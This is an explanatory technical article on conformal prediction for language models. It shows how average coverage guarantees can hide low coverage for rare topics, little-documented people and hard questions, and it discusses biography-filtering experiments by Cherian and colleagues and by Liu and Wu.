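# Undercoverage of rare topics and hard questions by conformal guarantees for language models

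## What an average coverage guarantee promises and what it permits

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold on a model's scores so that the model's outputs meet a success rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and co-authors introduced it in 1999, and researchers have applied it to language models since about 2023. It appeals to them partly because it needs no theory of why a model makes mistakes, only a sample of prompts on which someone has marked the mistakes.

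The guarantee applies to average coverage across the whole mix of prompts. It can hold even if coverage is far below 90% on obscure people, specialised subjects, languages with little training data or hard questions, provided that coverage is higher elsewhere. Simple arithmetic gives the largest possible shortfall on such prompts, but the actual shortfall has to be measured.

### How split conformal prediction sets its threshold

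Split conformal prediction, the commonly used version, sets the threshold on examples kept out of the model's training data. It has four steps.

1. Choose a target success rate, written 1 − α. For a 90% target, α is 0.1.
2. Collect n prompts, run the model on them, and have people or an automatic checker judge the outputs. These labelled prompts form the calibration set.
3. For each calibration prompt, compute a conformity score: the threshold value at which the output would just have been correct. (Many papers say "nonconformity score" for the same quantity.)
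4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". That score becomes the threshold for every later prompt.

With 99 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. With only eight prompts, the rank would be nine, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite by convention, so the system returns every candidate answer or deletes every claim.

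The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration and test prompts could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this assumption. Under exchangeability, a new prompt's conformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places among the n calibration scores. The chance that it falls at or below the threshold is therefore at least the chosen rank divided by n + 1. This bound is never less than 1 − α because the rank was rounded up, and it is 90/100 in the example with 99 prompts. A new output is correct whenever its conformity score does not exceed the threshold, so it is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

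The success rate has an upper bound as well as a lower one. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) gives the standard result that, if no two scores tie, the success rate lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts. With a thousand prompts, the bounds are about a tenth of a percentage point apart. Hitting the target almost exactly is usually good, but it leaves no surplus coverage that could benefit a badly served group.

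Coverage is the share of prompts on which the output meets the promise. Marginal coverage is that share over the whole mix of prompts, and group coverage is the share among prompts of one kind, such as one topic or language. The coverage gap is the target minus the group coverage, so it is positive when the group's coverage is below the target.

### Answer sets and filtered claims

Classical conformal prediction checks every possible label and keeps those that pass the threshold. A language model can produce too many texts to check them all. Researchers have found two main ways to avoid this exhaustive check, and these give different guarantees.

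One approach is to sample repeatedly. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample a model's answers to the same prompt and gather them into a prediction set. A rejection rule discards an answer that is too similar to one already in the set or whose estimated quality is too low. A stopping rule ends the sampling once the estimated confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples in their experiments. The standard for an acceptable answer depends on the task. For trivia questions, the answer had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. For chest X-ray reports, 14 medical labels that an automatic labeller read off the generated report had to match those from a radiologist's report.

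This design has three thresholds, so calibration requires more than computing a single quantile. For each candidate combination of thresholds, Quach and colleagues test the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the tolerance ε. They keep only the combinations for which they can reject that hypothesis on the calibration data, after correcting for multiple tests. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the prediction set contains at least one acceptable answer for at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts. It does not tell the user which answer in the set is acceptable. Sometimes no combination passes, for instance because the model rarely produces an acceptable answer within 20 tries, and the method then returns no valid setting.

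*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a simpler variant, which fits the four steps above directly. The system draws a fixed number of candidate answers, a separate verifier rates each one (lower is better), and the prediction set keeps every candidate rated at or below a global threshold. The conformity score of a calibration prompt is the lowest rating among its correct candidates. If none of the candidates is correct, no threshold can put a correct answer in the set.

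The other approach is claim filtering, which returns a single text with the doubtful parts removed. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into separate claims. Their best method for scoring claims drew five alternative answers to the same prompt and counted how many supported each claim. The method removes claims that score below a calibrated threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest back into prose. An answer's conformity score is the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. Suppose an answer makes four claims, supported by five, four, two and one of the alternatives, and the claim supported by two is false. A threshold of two would keep the false claim. A threshold of three removes it, along with the true claim supported by one alternative, so the conformity score is three if thresholds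 are whole numbers.

For filtered text, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the reference knowledge supports every remaining claim. A looser version allows a set fraction of false claims. An empty answer meets the guarantee because it makes no claims, so coverage is not very informative without retention, the share of the original claims that survive filtering. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For one Colombian high jumper, however, the filtered output only expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

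Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee is an average over both prompts and possible calibration sets. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about conformal prediction in general. A developer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold gets the coverage that one calibration set produces, which can differ from the average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this coverage follows a Beta distribution when the data are independent and there are no ties. For 99 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points. The second level of Quach and colleagues' guarantee, 1 − δ, addresses this variation between calibration sets.

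An average coverage guarantee applies to prompts as a whole, so coverage can fall below the target for some types of prompt. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold for a particular type of input. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that when a calibration set spans several tasks or users, factuality for any one of them may differ significantly from the target.

### The arithmetic of an average

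Divide the prompts into groups that do not overlap. Let group k make up a share p_k of all prompts and have coverage c_k. Then, with K groups,

marginal coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_K c_K.

This accounting identity holds for any model, any scoring method and any division into groups. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses it to explain why individual groups can be undercovered despite a marginal guarantee, since the guarantee fixes the left-hand side but lets the terms on the right vary.

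It is easiest to see how free they are by counting errors. If the overall error rate is at most α, the errors from a single group cannot use up more than that whole allowance. A group with share p and error rate e contributes p × e to the total, so p × e ≤ α, and

e ≤ min(1, α/p).

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the same inequality in the proof of its first lemma. At a 90% target, a group that makes up 40% of prompts can have an error rate of 0.1/0.4, or 25%, which means 75% coverage. A group that makes up 10% or less can have 0% coverage.

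| Group's share of all prompts | Lowest group coverage that a 90% target permits | At a 95% target | At a 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 75% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two well-known examples reach this limit. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs on 10% of men and on no women, and remarks that both men and women might object to calling 5% the probability of error. If men are half the population, 10% is the highest error rate for men that the inequality allows. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This is possible as long as patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total.

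These are worst cases, and a group reaches one only if coverage everywhere else is perfect. In a milder case, 90% of prompts are easy and have 94% coverage, while the other 10% are hard and have 54% coverage. The average is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90, exactly on target. Out of 1,000 prompts, 54 of the 900 easy ones fail and 46 of the 100 hard ones do. The four extra points of coverage on easy prompts offset the 36-point shortfall on hard ones because there are nine times as many easy prompts. Anyone who monitors only the total sees 100 failures in 1,000 and cannot tell this system from one that covers both groups at 90%.

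The developer could protect small groups by tightening the overall target. The table shows that they would have to calibrate for 99% coverage overall to be sure of 90% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of prompts. In claim filtering, that means deleting many more claims from every answer, including answers on which the model was already reliable.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

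The arithmetic allows gaps without producing them. They arise because different kinds of prompt need different thresholds and split conformal prediction supplies only one.

If each group had its own calibration set, its threshold would be the 90th percentile of its own conformity scores, and the hard group's threshold would usually be higher. Ignoring small-sample effects, the pooled threshold has to lie between the two, because a threshold above both would push average coverage over 90% and one below both would push it under. The pooled threshold is therefore stricter than the easy group needs and not strict enough for the hard group.

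In a toy model from Laplante, an input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the conformity score follows an exponential distribution with rate x + 1, so scores are on average twice as large at x = 0 as at x = 1. Coverage of 90% requires a threshold of about 2.30 at x = 0 and about 1.15 at x = 1. The single threshold that gives 90% coverage on average is about 1.6, which gives about 80% coverage at x = 0 and 96% at x = 1. A larger calibration set would not narrow this gap, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution.

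For language models, Ye and colleagues say that long mathematics questions and prompts about rare entities are likely to be undercovered, while prediction sets for easy prompts become larger than they need to be. Claim filtering, similarly, needlessly removes true claims from answers on well-known subjects. As expected, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found lower coverage in filtered biographies of people likely to be scarce in the training data. Later experiments with questions sorted by difficulty also found lower coverage for the harder ones.

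In claim filtering, a model can be less accurate on some topics without creating a coverage gap. An answer's highest-scoring false claim determines the answer's conformity score, because the threshold must rise above that claim's score before the answer becomes correct. A model could therefore make many more errors about obscure people than about famous ones and still show no gap, if the scoring method rated the extra false claims low enough for the filter to remove them. Accuracy matters more directly for sampled answers, where a prompt with no correct candidate fails at any threshold.

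At a 90% target, every group has 90% coverage if the 90th percentile of the conformity scores is the same in every group (again leaving aside ties and small samples), even if the score distributions differ in every other respect. Avoiding gaps at all targets requires a stronger condition. Laplante proves that, with independent draws from one source, coverage is equal for all inputs at every target and calibration size if and only if the score distribution does not depend on the input. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) shows that equal score distributions across groups are sufficient for equal coverage across them. Laplante also proves that coverage for an input can differ from marginal coverage by no more than the largest vertical distance between the cumulative score curve for that input and the pooled curve. Two groups whose curves stay within three percentage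 points of the pooled curve therefore cannot have a large coverage gap, however different their subjects.

### Coverage for every prompt, or for chosen groups

Vovk (2012) and Barber and colleagues explain why no method can give a useful guarantee for each prompt separately without further assumptions. People would naturally want such a guarantee, which would promise a 90% chance of a correct output for their particular question rather than for questions in general.

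Even if the calibration data suggest that questions of a certain kind have a certain kind of answer, the true answer to a particular question outside the sample could be quite different. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates this with a smooth curve that has a single tall spike at a point where nobody has taken a measurement. The data look the same with or without the spike. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at that point, whatever the curve's true shape, has to allow for a spike of any height, so it must include each possible answer at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other unseen point.

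In Vovk's version for classification, each possible label must enter the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. On a multiple-choice question with four options and a 90% target, the set would therefore have to contain at least 3.6 options on average. A rule that ignores the question and randomly returns all four options 90% of the time and none otherwise meets the same target with an average of 3.6 options.

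Inputs that recur are an exception. If users ask a system the same question thousands of times, the developer can calibrate on that question alone. Text prompts are discrete, so the theorem for continuous inputs does not strictly apply to them. But the method for discrete inputs needs a separate threshold for each input, and an input with no calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, which produces the same useless output. Most prompts to a language model are new, so they have no calibration examples.

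Asking only for protection of all sufficiently large groups doesn't help much either. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without anyone having to name the groups. One crude way to get it is to run the ordinary procedure at the stricter error rate α × δ. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the overall target would be 99.5%. Their main theorem shows that, for continuously distributed inputs, no method can do essentially better than this, judged by the width of the predictions. There are too many possible groups, including contrived ones that consist of only the inputs where the method fails.

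Coverage can still be guaranteed for groups chosen in advance. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) defines group-conditional coverage as coverage equal to 1 − α within every such group. If the groups do not overlap, it is enough to compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration prompts. The paper extends this to overlapping groups, so that a question may count as both "medicine" and "Swahili". Its method fits a threshold that depends on the prompt's groups, using quantile regression, which estimates percentiles instead of means. Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case with a single group that contains every prompt.

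Keeping coverage close to the target in every group takes a lot of calibration data. For the non-randomised version of their method, Gibbs and colleagues show that coverage in a group is at least the target, 1 − α, and exceeds it by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) × p, where n is the number of calibration prompts and p is the group's share of prompts. With ten groups, 9,999 calibration prompts and a group share of 5%, the excess is at most two percentage points. With 999 prompts the limit is 20 points, which is no constraint at a 90% target because coverage cannot exceed 100%. Small groups therefore tend to get either very cautious outputs or no useful guarantee.

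Coverage within each group is also an average over its subgroups. A 90% guarantee for medical questions therefore allows zero coverage on questions about a rare disease, if those make up a tenth of the group. Someone still has to decide which populations matter enough to have their own guarantee.

### How precisely a test can measure group coverage

Since a marginal guarantee leaves group coverage open, the only way to know it for an existing system is to test the system on labelled prompts from the group. Such a measurement has sampling error. If a fixed threshold gives coverage c on n independent test prompts, the standard error is

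√(c(1 − c)/n).

Whether chance could explain a group's low coverage depends on the number of test prompts in that group, not in the whole test. Suppose a group shows 85% coverage against a 90% target. If it has 50 test prompts, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/50), or about five percentage points. That is as large as the gap, so chance alone could easily explain the shortfall. With 1,000 prompts in the group, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the same gap is more than four standard errors.

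Many studies randomly split one labelled dataset into calibration and test halves, repeat this hundreds of times and average the results. Repeating the split averages out the luck of any one division but adds no new prompts. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 prompts per dataset in half 1,000 times. Average factuality followed the target closely, but results from single splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Both halves contribute to that spread because 25 prompts are too few to set the threshold precisely or to measure the resulting factuality precisely.

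Selection also distorts worst-group coverage, the lowest coverage among the groups a study examined. If ten groups all have a true coverage of 90% and each has 50 test prompts, the lowest of the ten measurements will typically be around 83% or 84% by chance.

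## Biographies of little-read people

Short biographies are a convenient test of group coverage because a researcher can ask a model about thousands of people, check the answers against Wikipedia, and use each article's page views as a rough measure of how well known the person is. In an early demonstration of uneven coverage, Cherian and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single threshold left too many biographies of little-read people with more false claims than the guarantee allowed. A threshold that varied with page views brought the error rate close to the target, but it deleted more of what the model had written about those people. The experiment used only GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, and included very few people from the least-read group.

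### Making and labelling the biographies

Researchers sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each person. They then had GPT-4o, a stronger model, split each biography into separate claims. To improve the splitting, they gave GPT-4o worked examples from earlier research, choosing those most similar to each sentence.

The next step was to decide which claims were true. Mohri and Hashimoto had relied on people who verified their judgments with Google, according to Lee's seminar slides, *Conformal Prediction in LLMs* (2025). That is too slow for thousands of biographies. Cherian and colleagues instead adapted FActScore, a procedure that Min and co-authors introduced in 2023. As *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) describes it, FActScore basically converts a long text into small factual claims and labels each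 one true or false. In the adapted version, a language model did the labelling in three steps.

1. A search formula called BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with a query, found the Wikipedia passages most relevant to the person.
2. The labelling model received those passages and the claim, along with the labels it had already given to earlier claims in the same biography. The earlier labels were there to keep its judgments consistent.
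3. The model answered "true" or "false".

A "false" label therefore means that the model found no support for the claim in the passages. A true claim that Wikipedia omits can count as an error, and this may happen more often for people with short articles.

### The frequency score and the allowance of three errors

Nobody has checked the claims in a new biography, so the filter needs a score that can be computed without these labels. The main comparison used Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, which here compares each claim with five alternative biographies from GPT-3.5-Turbo. A claim got 1 point for each text that supported it, 0 for each that did not mention it, and −1 for each that contradicted it. The score is the average of these five values. A claim that three of the texts support and two leave out scores 0.6. If one of those two texts contradicted it instead, the score would be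 0.4.

The score relies on a model's tendency to repeat what it knows and vary what it makes up. This can fail if the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance by confusing an obscure person with a famous namesake. The score can also take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the filter keeps or deletes all claims with the same value together unless something breaks the ties.

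The sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, is unclear. Cherian and colleagues give it as 5, while Lee gives it as 1.0 for the original version of the score. The 5 may be a slip, since it is also the number of extra biographies. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know the temperature, because a higher one makes the texts agree with each other less often, which lowers the scores.

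The scores were less reliable indicators of whether a claim was true for biographies than for the medical questions in the same paper. To promise no false claims, the authors would have had to either delete much of the text or accept a low chance of keeping that promise, so they allowed up to three false claims in each filtered biography. A biography's conformity score was the lowest threshold that left at most three false claims.

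A biography might contain five false claims that score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A threshold just above 0.4 leaves three of them, which is acceptable. Removing all five would require a threshold above 1.0, the highest possible score, so the filter would delete the whole biography.

In this experiment, a filtered biography counts as an error if it contains at least four false claims. This limit is the same regardless of the biography's length, so it is easier for short biographies to meet. A biography with three false claims and one true one counts as a success, as does any biography that the filter cuts down to three claims or fewer. A 90% success rate therefore does not mean that 90% of the biographies are accurate.

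### Error rates by number of readers

Cherian and colleagues ran 200 trials with a target error rate of 10%, each using 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They compared Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold with their own method, and sorted people into five bands by how many views their Wikipedia pages received in January 2023.

The table shows the size of each band, with the numbers of people calculated from the published shares and the 8,390 biographies in each trial. The last column shows the standard error of an error rate measured on everyone in the band, assuming the true rate is 10%.

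| Page views in January 2023 | Share of the data | People in all (approx.) | Test people per trial (approx.) | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | 8.7% | 730 | 220 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 30.9% | 2,590 | 770 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 39.5% | 3,310 | 990 | 0.5 |
| 100 to 999 | 19.3% | 1,620 | 480 | 0.7 |
| Under 100 | 1.5% | 126 | 37 | 2.7 |

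The top band looks surprisingly large, given that it requires a million views in one month. Either the sample leans heavily towards celebrities or the published band limits are wrong. In either case, the comparison between more-read and less-read people is still valid as long as the bands are in the right order.

The error rate varied from band to band with the single threshold, but with the authors' method it stayed close to 10% whatever the number of page views. The paper shows these error rates only as box plots, so it gives no exact coverage gap for any band. The plot's vertical axis ends at about 35%, which roughly indicates the largest error rates in individual trials, but the averages must be lower. The authors have released their data and code, so other researchers could calculate the exact rates.

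The direction of the gap is clearer than its size. The paper's method kept fewer claims about little-read people than the single threshold did, so it must have applied a stricter threshold to them. A stricter threshold can remove false claims but cannot add any. If the stricter threshold was needed to bring the error rate down to about 10%, the single threshold must have produced a higher rate. For widely read people, the method kept more claims and still met the target, so the single threshold had been stricter than necessary.

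The overall error rate limits how large the gaps could have been. If it is 10%, the error rate cannot exceed about 25% in the middle band, 32% in the band above it, or 52% among people with 100 to 999 views. The highest and lowest bands have no such limit because each holds less than a tenth of the data.

More moderate gaps would not show in the overall error rate. The two least-read bands hold 20.8% of the people, and their error rate could be 20% while the overall rate stayed at 10%, if the rate in the other three bands was about 7.4%. Even if every biography of a person with fewer than 100 views failed, those failures would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

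### What the varying threshold achieved and what it cost

The authors' method did not calculate a separate threshold for each band in this comparison. It fitted a smooth curve,

threshold = β₀ + β₁v + β₂v² + β₃v³,

where v is the number of page views and the four coefficients come from quantile regression. A few very popular pages could have caused numerical problems, so the authors capped v at its 95th percentile.

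This curve's guarantee is weaker than a separate guarantee for each band. In the randomised version of the method, coverage is 90% in the ordinary average over people and in averages that weight each person by v, v² or v³. These conditions prevent a steady rise or fall in coverage as page views increase, but they allow coverage to be too low in one band and too high in another.

They are especially poor at distinguishing between little-read people. If the published band limits are right, more than 5% of the people had at least a million views, so the cap on v is at least a million too. On that scale, 50 views and 900 views are almost the same, so people with those counts get practically the same threshold unless the curve is extremely steep near zero. The method can correct for the difference between obscure and famous people, but it can do little to give the most obscure people extra protection.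 Accurate coverage in the lowest band would then mean that those people happened to need about the same threshold as people with a few hundred views.

A separate threshold for the lowest band would solve that problem, but it would be calibrated on only about 88 people in each trial. With so few, the coverage of a 90% threshold varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A smooth curve is steadier because it also uses data from people in other bands.

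Coverage improved for little-read people, but retention fell, so their filtered biographies became shorter, while those of widely read people became longer. Someone looking up an obscure person gets either a fuller text whose guarantee fails too often or a shorter one whose guarantee holds.

Cherian and colleagues also tested a way to keep more of the text by weakening the guarantee. The system aimed to retain at least 80% of the claims and attached a probability of at most 90% to each biography. It used other biographies to set how much risk of error to accept, choosing a level that should meet the retention goal in about three quarters of similar cases. Across 100 random splits, each tested on 381 people, the stated probabilities roughly matched the observed success rates. With this approach, readers see a lower probability when the model does poorly on a person, rather than losing text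 as they would under the fixed 90% guarantee.

Better claim scores can also reduce the amount of text lost. In a further comparison, the researchers combined three scores that take less computation than the frequency score: the model's stated confidence in a claim, the claim's position in the biography, and the probability the model assigned to the claim being true. Choosing the weights to maximise retention kept more claims than weighting the three equally, with the target error rate still at 10%. The amount of text lost therefore depends partly on the score, so results for one score do not show the least text a developer would have to remove to close the gap.

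### How much 126 people can show

The weakest evidence concerns the people with the fewest readers. A single trial tests about 37 of them. If their true error rate is 10%, the standard error in one trial is

√(0.1 × 0.9/37) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. Using all 126 people brings it down to 2.7 points. By chance alone, a true error rate of 10% could then show up as anything from about 5% to about 15%. If the measured rate were 20%, true rates from about 13% to 27% would be plausible. The result would be good evidence of a gap but would leave its size very uncertain.

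Running 200 trials does not help much, because they all draw on the same 126 people, each of whom appears in the test set about 60 times. The model wrote one main biography per person, and the labels stay the same in every trial. The threshold hardly changes either, since nearly 6,000 biographies determine it each time. A biography that fails in one trial will therefore fail in almost every other trial that includes it in the test set.

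Treating the trials as independent would amount to claiming a sample of 7,500 people in this band, and would give a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. The real standard error is nearly eight times as large. For the same reason, the spread of a box plot shows how much results vary across different splits of the same people, and is not a confidence interval for new people.

The comparison between the two methods is somewhat more certain than either error rate, because both methods filtered the same biographies. Suppose the stricter threshold fixed a tenth of the 126 biographies and made none worse. The standard error of that ten-point improvement would be about 2.7 points. It would be about 4.5 points if each method had filtered biographies of a different set of 126 people, with error rates of 20% and 10%.

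People with 100 to 999 views provide much better evidence, because there are about 1,620 of them, enough to distinguish an error rate of 12% from the 10% target. This band is the main evidence that a single threshold undercovers little-read people. The lowest band is too small to show whether undercoverage keeps getting worse as readership approaches zero, or to confirm the corrected method's accuracy there more precisely than to within about five points.

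Page views add uncertainty beyond sampling error, because they measure how many people read an article, which only approximates how much the model learned about its subject. A minor figure who was in the news in January 2023 could have many views but little text in the training data. Including such people in the popular bands would tend to make the difference between bands look smaller than it is. The size of the gap also depends on who is in the sample. If the calibration set had included more little-read people, the single threshold would have been stricter, and coverage for them would have been higher.

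### Allowing no false claims

In the appendix, Cherian and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without the three-error allowance. They compared several versions of their own method, all of which used page views. This time the fitted thresholds included a separate term for each band, which guarantees coverage within each band. The plots show retention by band, the probabilities the method could guarantee, and how well those guarantees held.

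The guarantees were well calibrated but weak. When the method adjusted the guaranteed probability to keep more of the text, it was unlikely to guarantee more than a 50% chance that a biography contained no false claims. This result is the stated reason for allowing three false claims.

These tests did not include the single threshold, so they do not show whether it also undercovers little-read people when no errors are allowed. If more than 10% of all biographies contained a false claim with the top frequency score of 1.0, a single threshold with a 90% target would have to be above 1.0. The filter would then delete every claim, so coverage would be 100% in every band and the gap would disappear. With three errors allowed, this would happen only if more than 10% of biographies contained at least four false claims with the top score.

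## Biographies grouped by Wikidata entries, nationality and sex

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024, revised 2025), Terrance Liu and Zhiwei Steven Wu grouped people by several attributes at once, including nationality, sex and how much structured information about them exists online. Coverage was close to its target on average but further off within groups. Their clearest coverage result is that one of two standard methods missed a 90% target by about six percentage points for the least-documented people. They report only the size of each miss, so it is unclear whether coverage for those people was too low or too high.

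### The people, the claims and the groups

Liu and Wu took 8,541 people from Natural Questions, a dataset of real queries to Google's search engine. They included people named in a question's short answer or in the accompanying Wikipedia article, as long as Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, had a matching entry. They wanted a sample of the public figures users might ask a language model about.

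Two small open models wrote the biographies. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat produced about 24 claims per person, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct produced about 35. Both date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models.

Each claim again received a frequency score, this time based on how many of four extra biographies from the same model supported it, as judged by a separate program called AlignScore. Most scores were therefore close to 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. The revised paper also used two other scores, based on asking the model whether a claim was true and how confident it was. The guarantee was stricter than in the page-view experiment because it allowed no false claims in a filtered biography.

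Llama 2 7B Chat also split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia passages, with help from a second language model. Such a small model makes mistakes. For example, it accepted the claim that the work of the Greek philosopher Anaximander survives, although only a fragment does. These errors may again be more common in some groups than in others.

The groups came from five attributes:

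- the number of Wikidata properties, which are recorded facts such as a birthplace or an employer, in four bands (under 25, 25 to 49, 50 to 99, and 100 or more);
- nationality, in four broad regions;
- sex or gender;
- whether the entry lists a sport;
- whether it links to the film database IMDb.

The number of properties serves as a rough measure of how well documented a person is.

Liu and Wu grouped people by each attribute and each pair of attributes, then dropped any group that made up less than 5% of the test set. This left 77 groups, such as women, North Americans and North American women. One person can belong to up to 15 of them, five based on a single attribute and ten on a pair.

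### Setting thresholds when groups overlap

If groups do not overlap, a developer can calibrate each one separately. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), a later paper on claim filtering, takes this approach. If groups overlap, a North American woman might have one threshold as a woman and another as a North American. Using the strictest threshold that applies to her is safe, but Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that this rule systematically produces too much coverage. They developed two alternatives, which Liu and Wu adapted to biographies.

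The first adapts split conformal prediction. It starts with the usual single threshold and finds the group with the largest value of

share of people in the group × (target coverage − group coverage)².

The procedure then replaces the threshold for everyone in that group with one calculated from the group's own calibration biographies. It repeats this until the largest score stops falling or it has made 100 repairs. A group with 20% of the people and a five-point error scores 0.0005, while one with 5% of the people and an eight-point error scores 0.00032, so the larger group is repaired first even though its error is smaller. A later repair can partly undo an earlier one, because some people belong to both groups.

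The second alternative, like the page-view method, builds on quantile regression. Even its standard version, which ignores groups, gives different biographies different thresholds. It takes the scores of all the claims in a biography, stretches or shrinks the list to 25 numbers, and uses them to predict the biography's conformity score. The group-aware version adds a term for each group that raises or lowers the threshold for all the group's members.

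These extra terms work because of the way the regression penalises mistakes. If a biography has conformity score s and receives threshold t, the penalty at a 90% target is

0.9 × (s − t) if s is above t, and 0.1 × (t − s) otherwise.

Suppose a group has coverage c, and the regression raises the threshold for all its members by a tiny amount ε. The covered share, c, now costs 0.1ε more per person, and the uncovered share, 1 − c, costs 0.9ε less. The average change is

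0.1εc − 0.9ε(1 − c) = ε(c − 0.9).

Raising the threshold reduces the penalty when a group's coverage is below 90%, and lowering it reduces the penalty when coverage is above 90%, so the penalty is lowest only when coverage is 90%. This holds for every group with its own term, however much the groups overlap.

Liu and Wu's version falls somewhat short of this ideal. To save computation, they included terms for single attributes but not for pairs, so the fit does not directly control coverage for North Americans with few Wikidata properties. They also added a penalty on large coefficients, which can keep the fit from reaching the target. The argument concerns the calibration data, so coverage may differ for new people. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a version with a final conformal step, which subtracts each fitted threshold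 from the conformity score and applies the usual ranking rule to the differences. Liu and Wu do not describe such a step, so their average coverage depends on how well the regression fits.

### Errors at the 90% target

The researchers used 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged results over ten random splits. They tried targets from 50% to 90%. All four methods came close to the target on average, but they did less well within groups. The mean absolute error, which is the distance from the target averaged across groups, reached about ten percentage points in some settings. The group-aware methods had lower mean errors than their standard counterparts at every target.

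At the 90% target, the paper lists the five groups that improved most and the five that improved least when each method took groups into account. With standard quantile regression, coverage for people with the fewest Wikidata properties was off by 5.6 points for Llama and 6.6 points for Mistral. The error was 8.0 points for the North Americans among them. The group-aware version cut the errors for the whole group to 1.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral.

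Split conformal prediction had smaller errors than quantile regression, mostly three to four points in the groups listed. For Mistral, its five most improved groups had an average error of 3.6 points before correction, compared with 7.3 points for the five most improved under quantile regression. One possible reason quantile regression did worse, despite using more information, is that it learns what a pattern of claim scores means from the whole sample, and the same pattern may mean something different for people about whom the model has little information. Liu and Wu do not test this explanation.

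The groups also differ between the two methods. With split conformal prediction, several of the most improved groups contain the best-documented people, so these results do not show a simple pattern of more errors for less-documented people.

Overall, each method kept similar numbers of claims and left similar numbers of biographies empty with or without group-aware fitting. This is better than the page-view experiment, where biographies of little-read people lost text, but the comparison is loose because gains in one group could offset losses in another in these totals.

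The results for the repair method need some caution because Liu and Wu say they ran it on the calibration and test sets at the same time. This is harmless if they only applied each new threshold to the test set. But if test labels influenced which group to repair or when to stop, the errors after repair would look too small.

### Errors without a direction

An absolute error of six points at a 90% target could mean 84% coverage, which violates the guarantee, or 96%, which is overcautious. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so only an error above ten points would prove undercoverage. None of the errors quoted above for the 90% target is that large.

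Average coverage does not show which groups are undercovered either. If coverage is six points below the target for the least-documented people, it must average slightly above the target for everyone else, but the overall average could be the same if the least-documented people were above the target and everyone else slightly below it.

Given the page-view experiment, it is reasonable to guess that a single threshold undercovers poorly documented people. The same guess does not apply to quantile regression, which gives each biography its own threshold and could easily overcorrect. Split conformal prediction probably overcovers the best-documented people, as it does widely read people. If so, some of the improvement comes from restoring true claims rather than removing false ones. For Anaximander, both standard methods returned nothing, while both group-aware methods kept the same five claims.

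Studies that report the direction of coverage errors show how much it matters. In a synthetic test with 20 overlapping groups, *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that split conformal prediction undercovered groups with highly variable outcomes and overcovered those with less variable ones, a difference that absolute errors would hide. In *Beyond Procedure* (2026), a model classified existing biographies by occupation. A single threshold produced coverage of 90.9% for women and 88.2% for men, and separate thresholds brought both within about 0.1 points of 90%. The single threshold's absolute errors, 0.9 and 1.8 points, would not show that men were the undercovered group.

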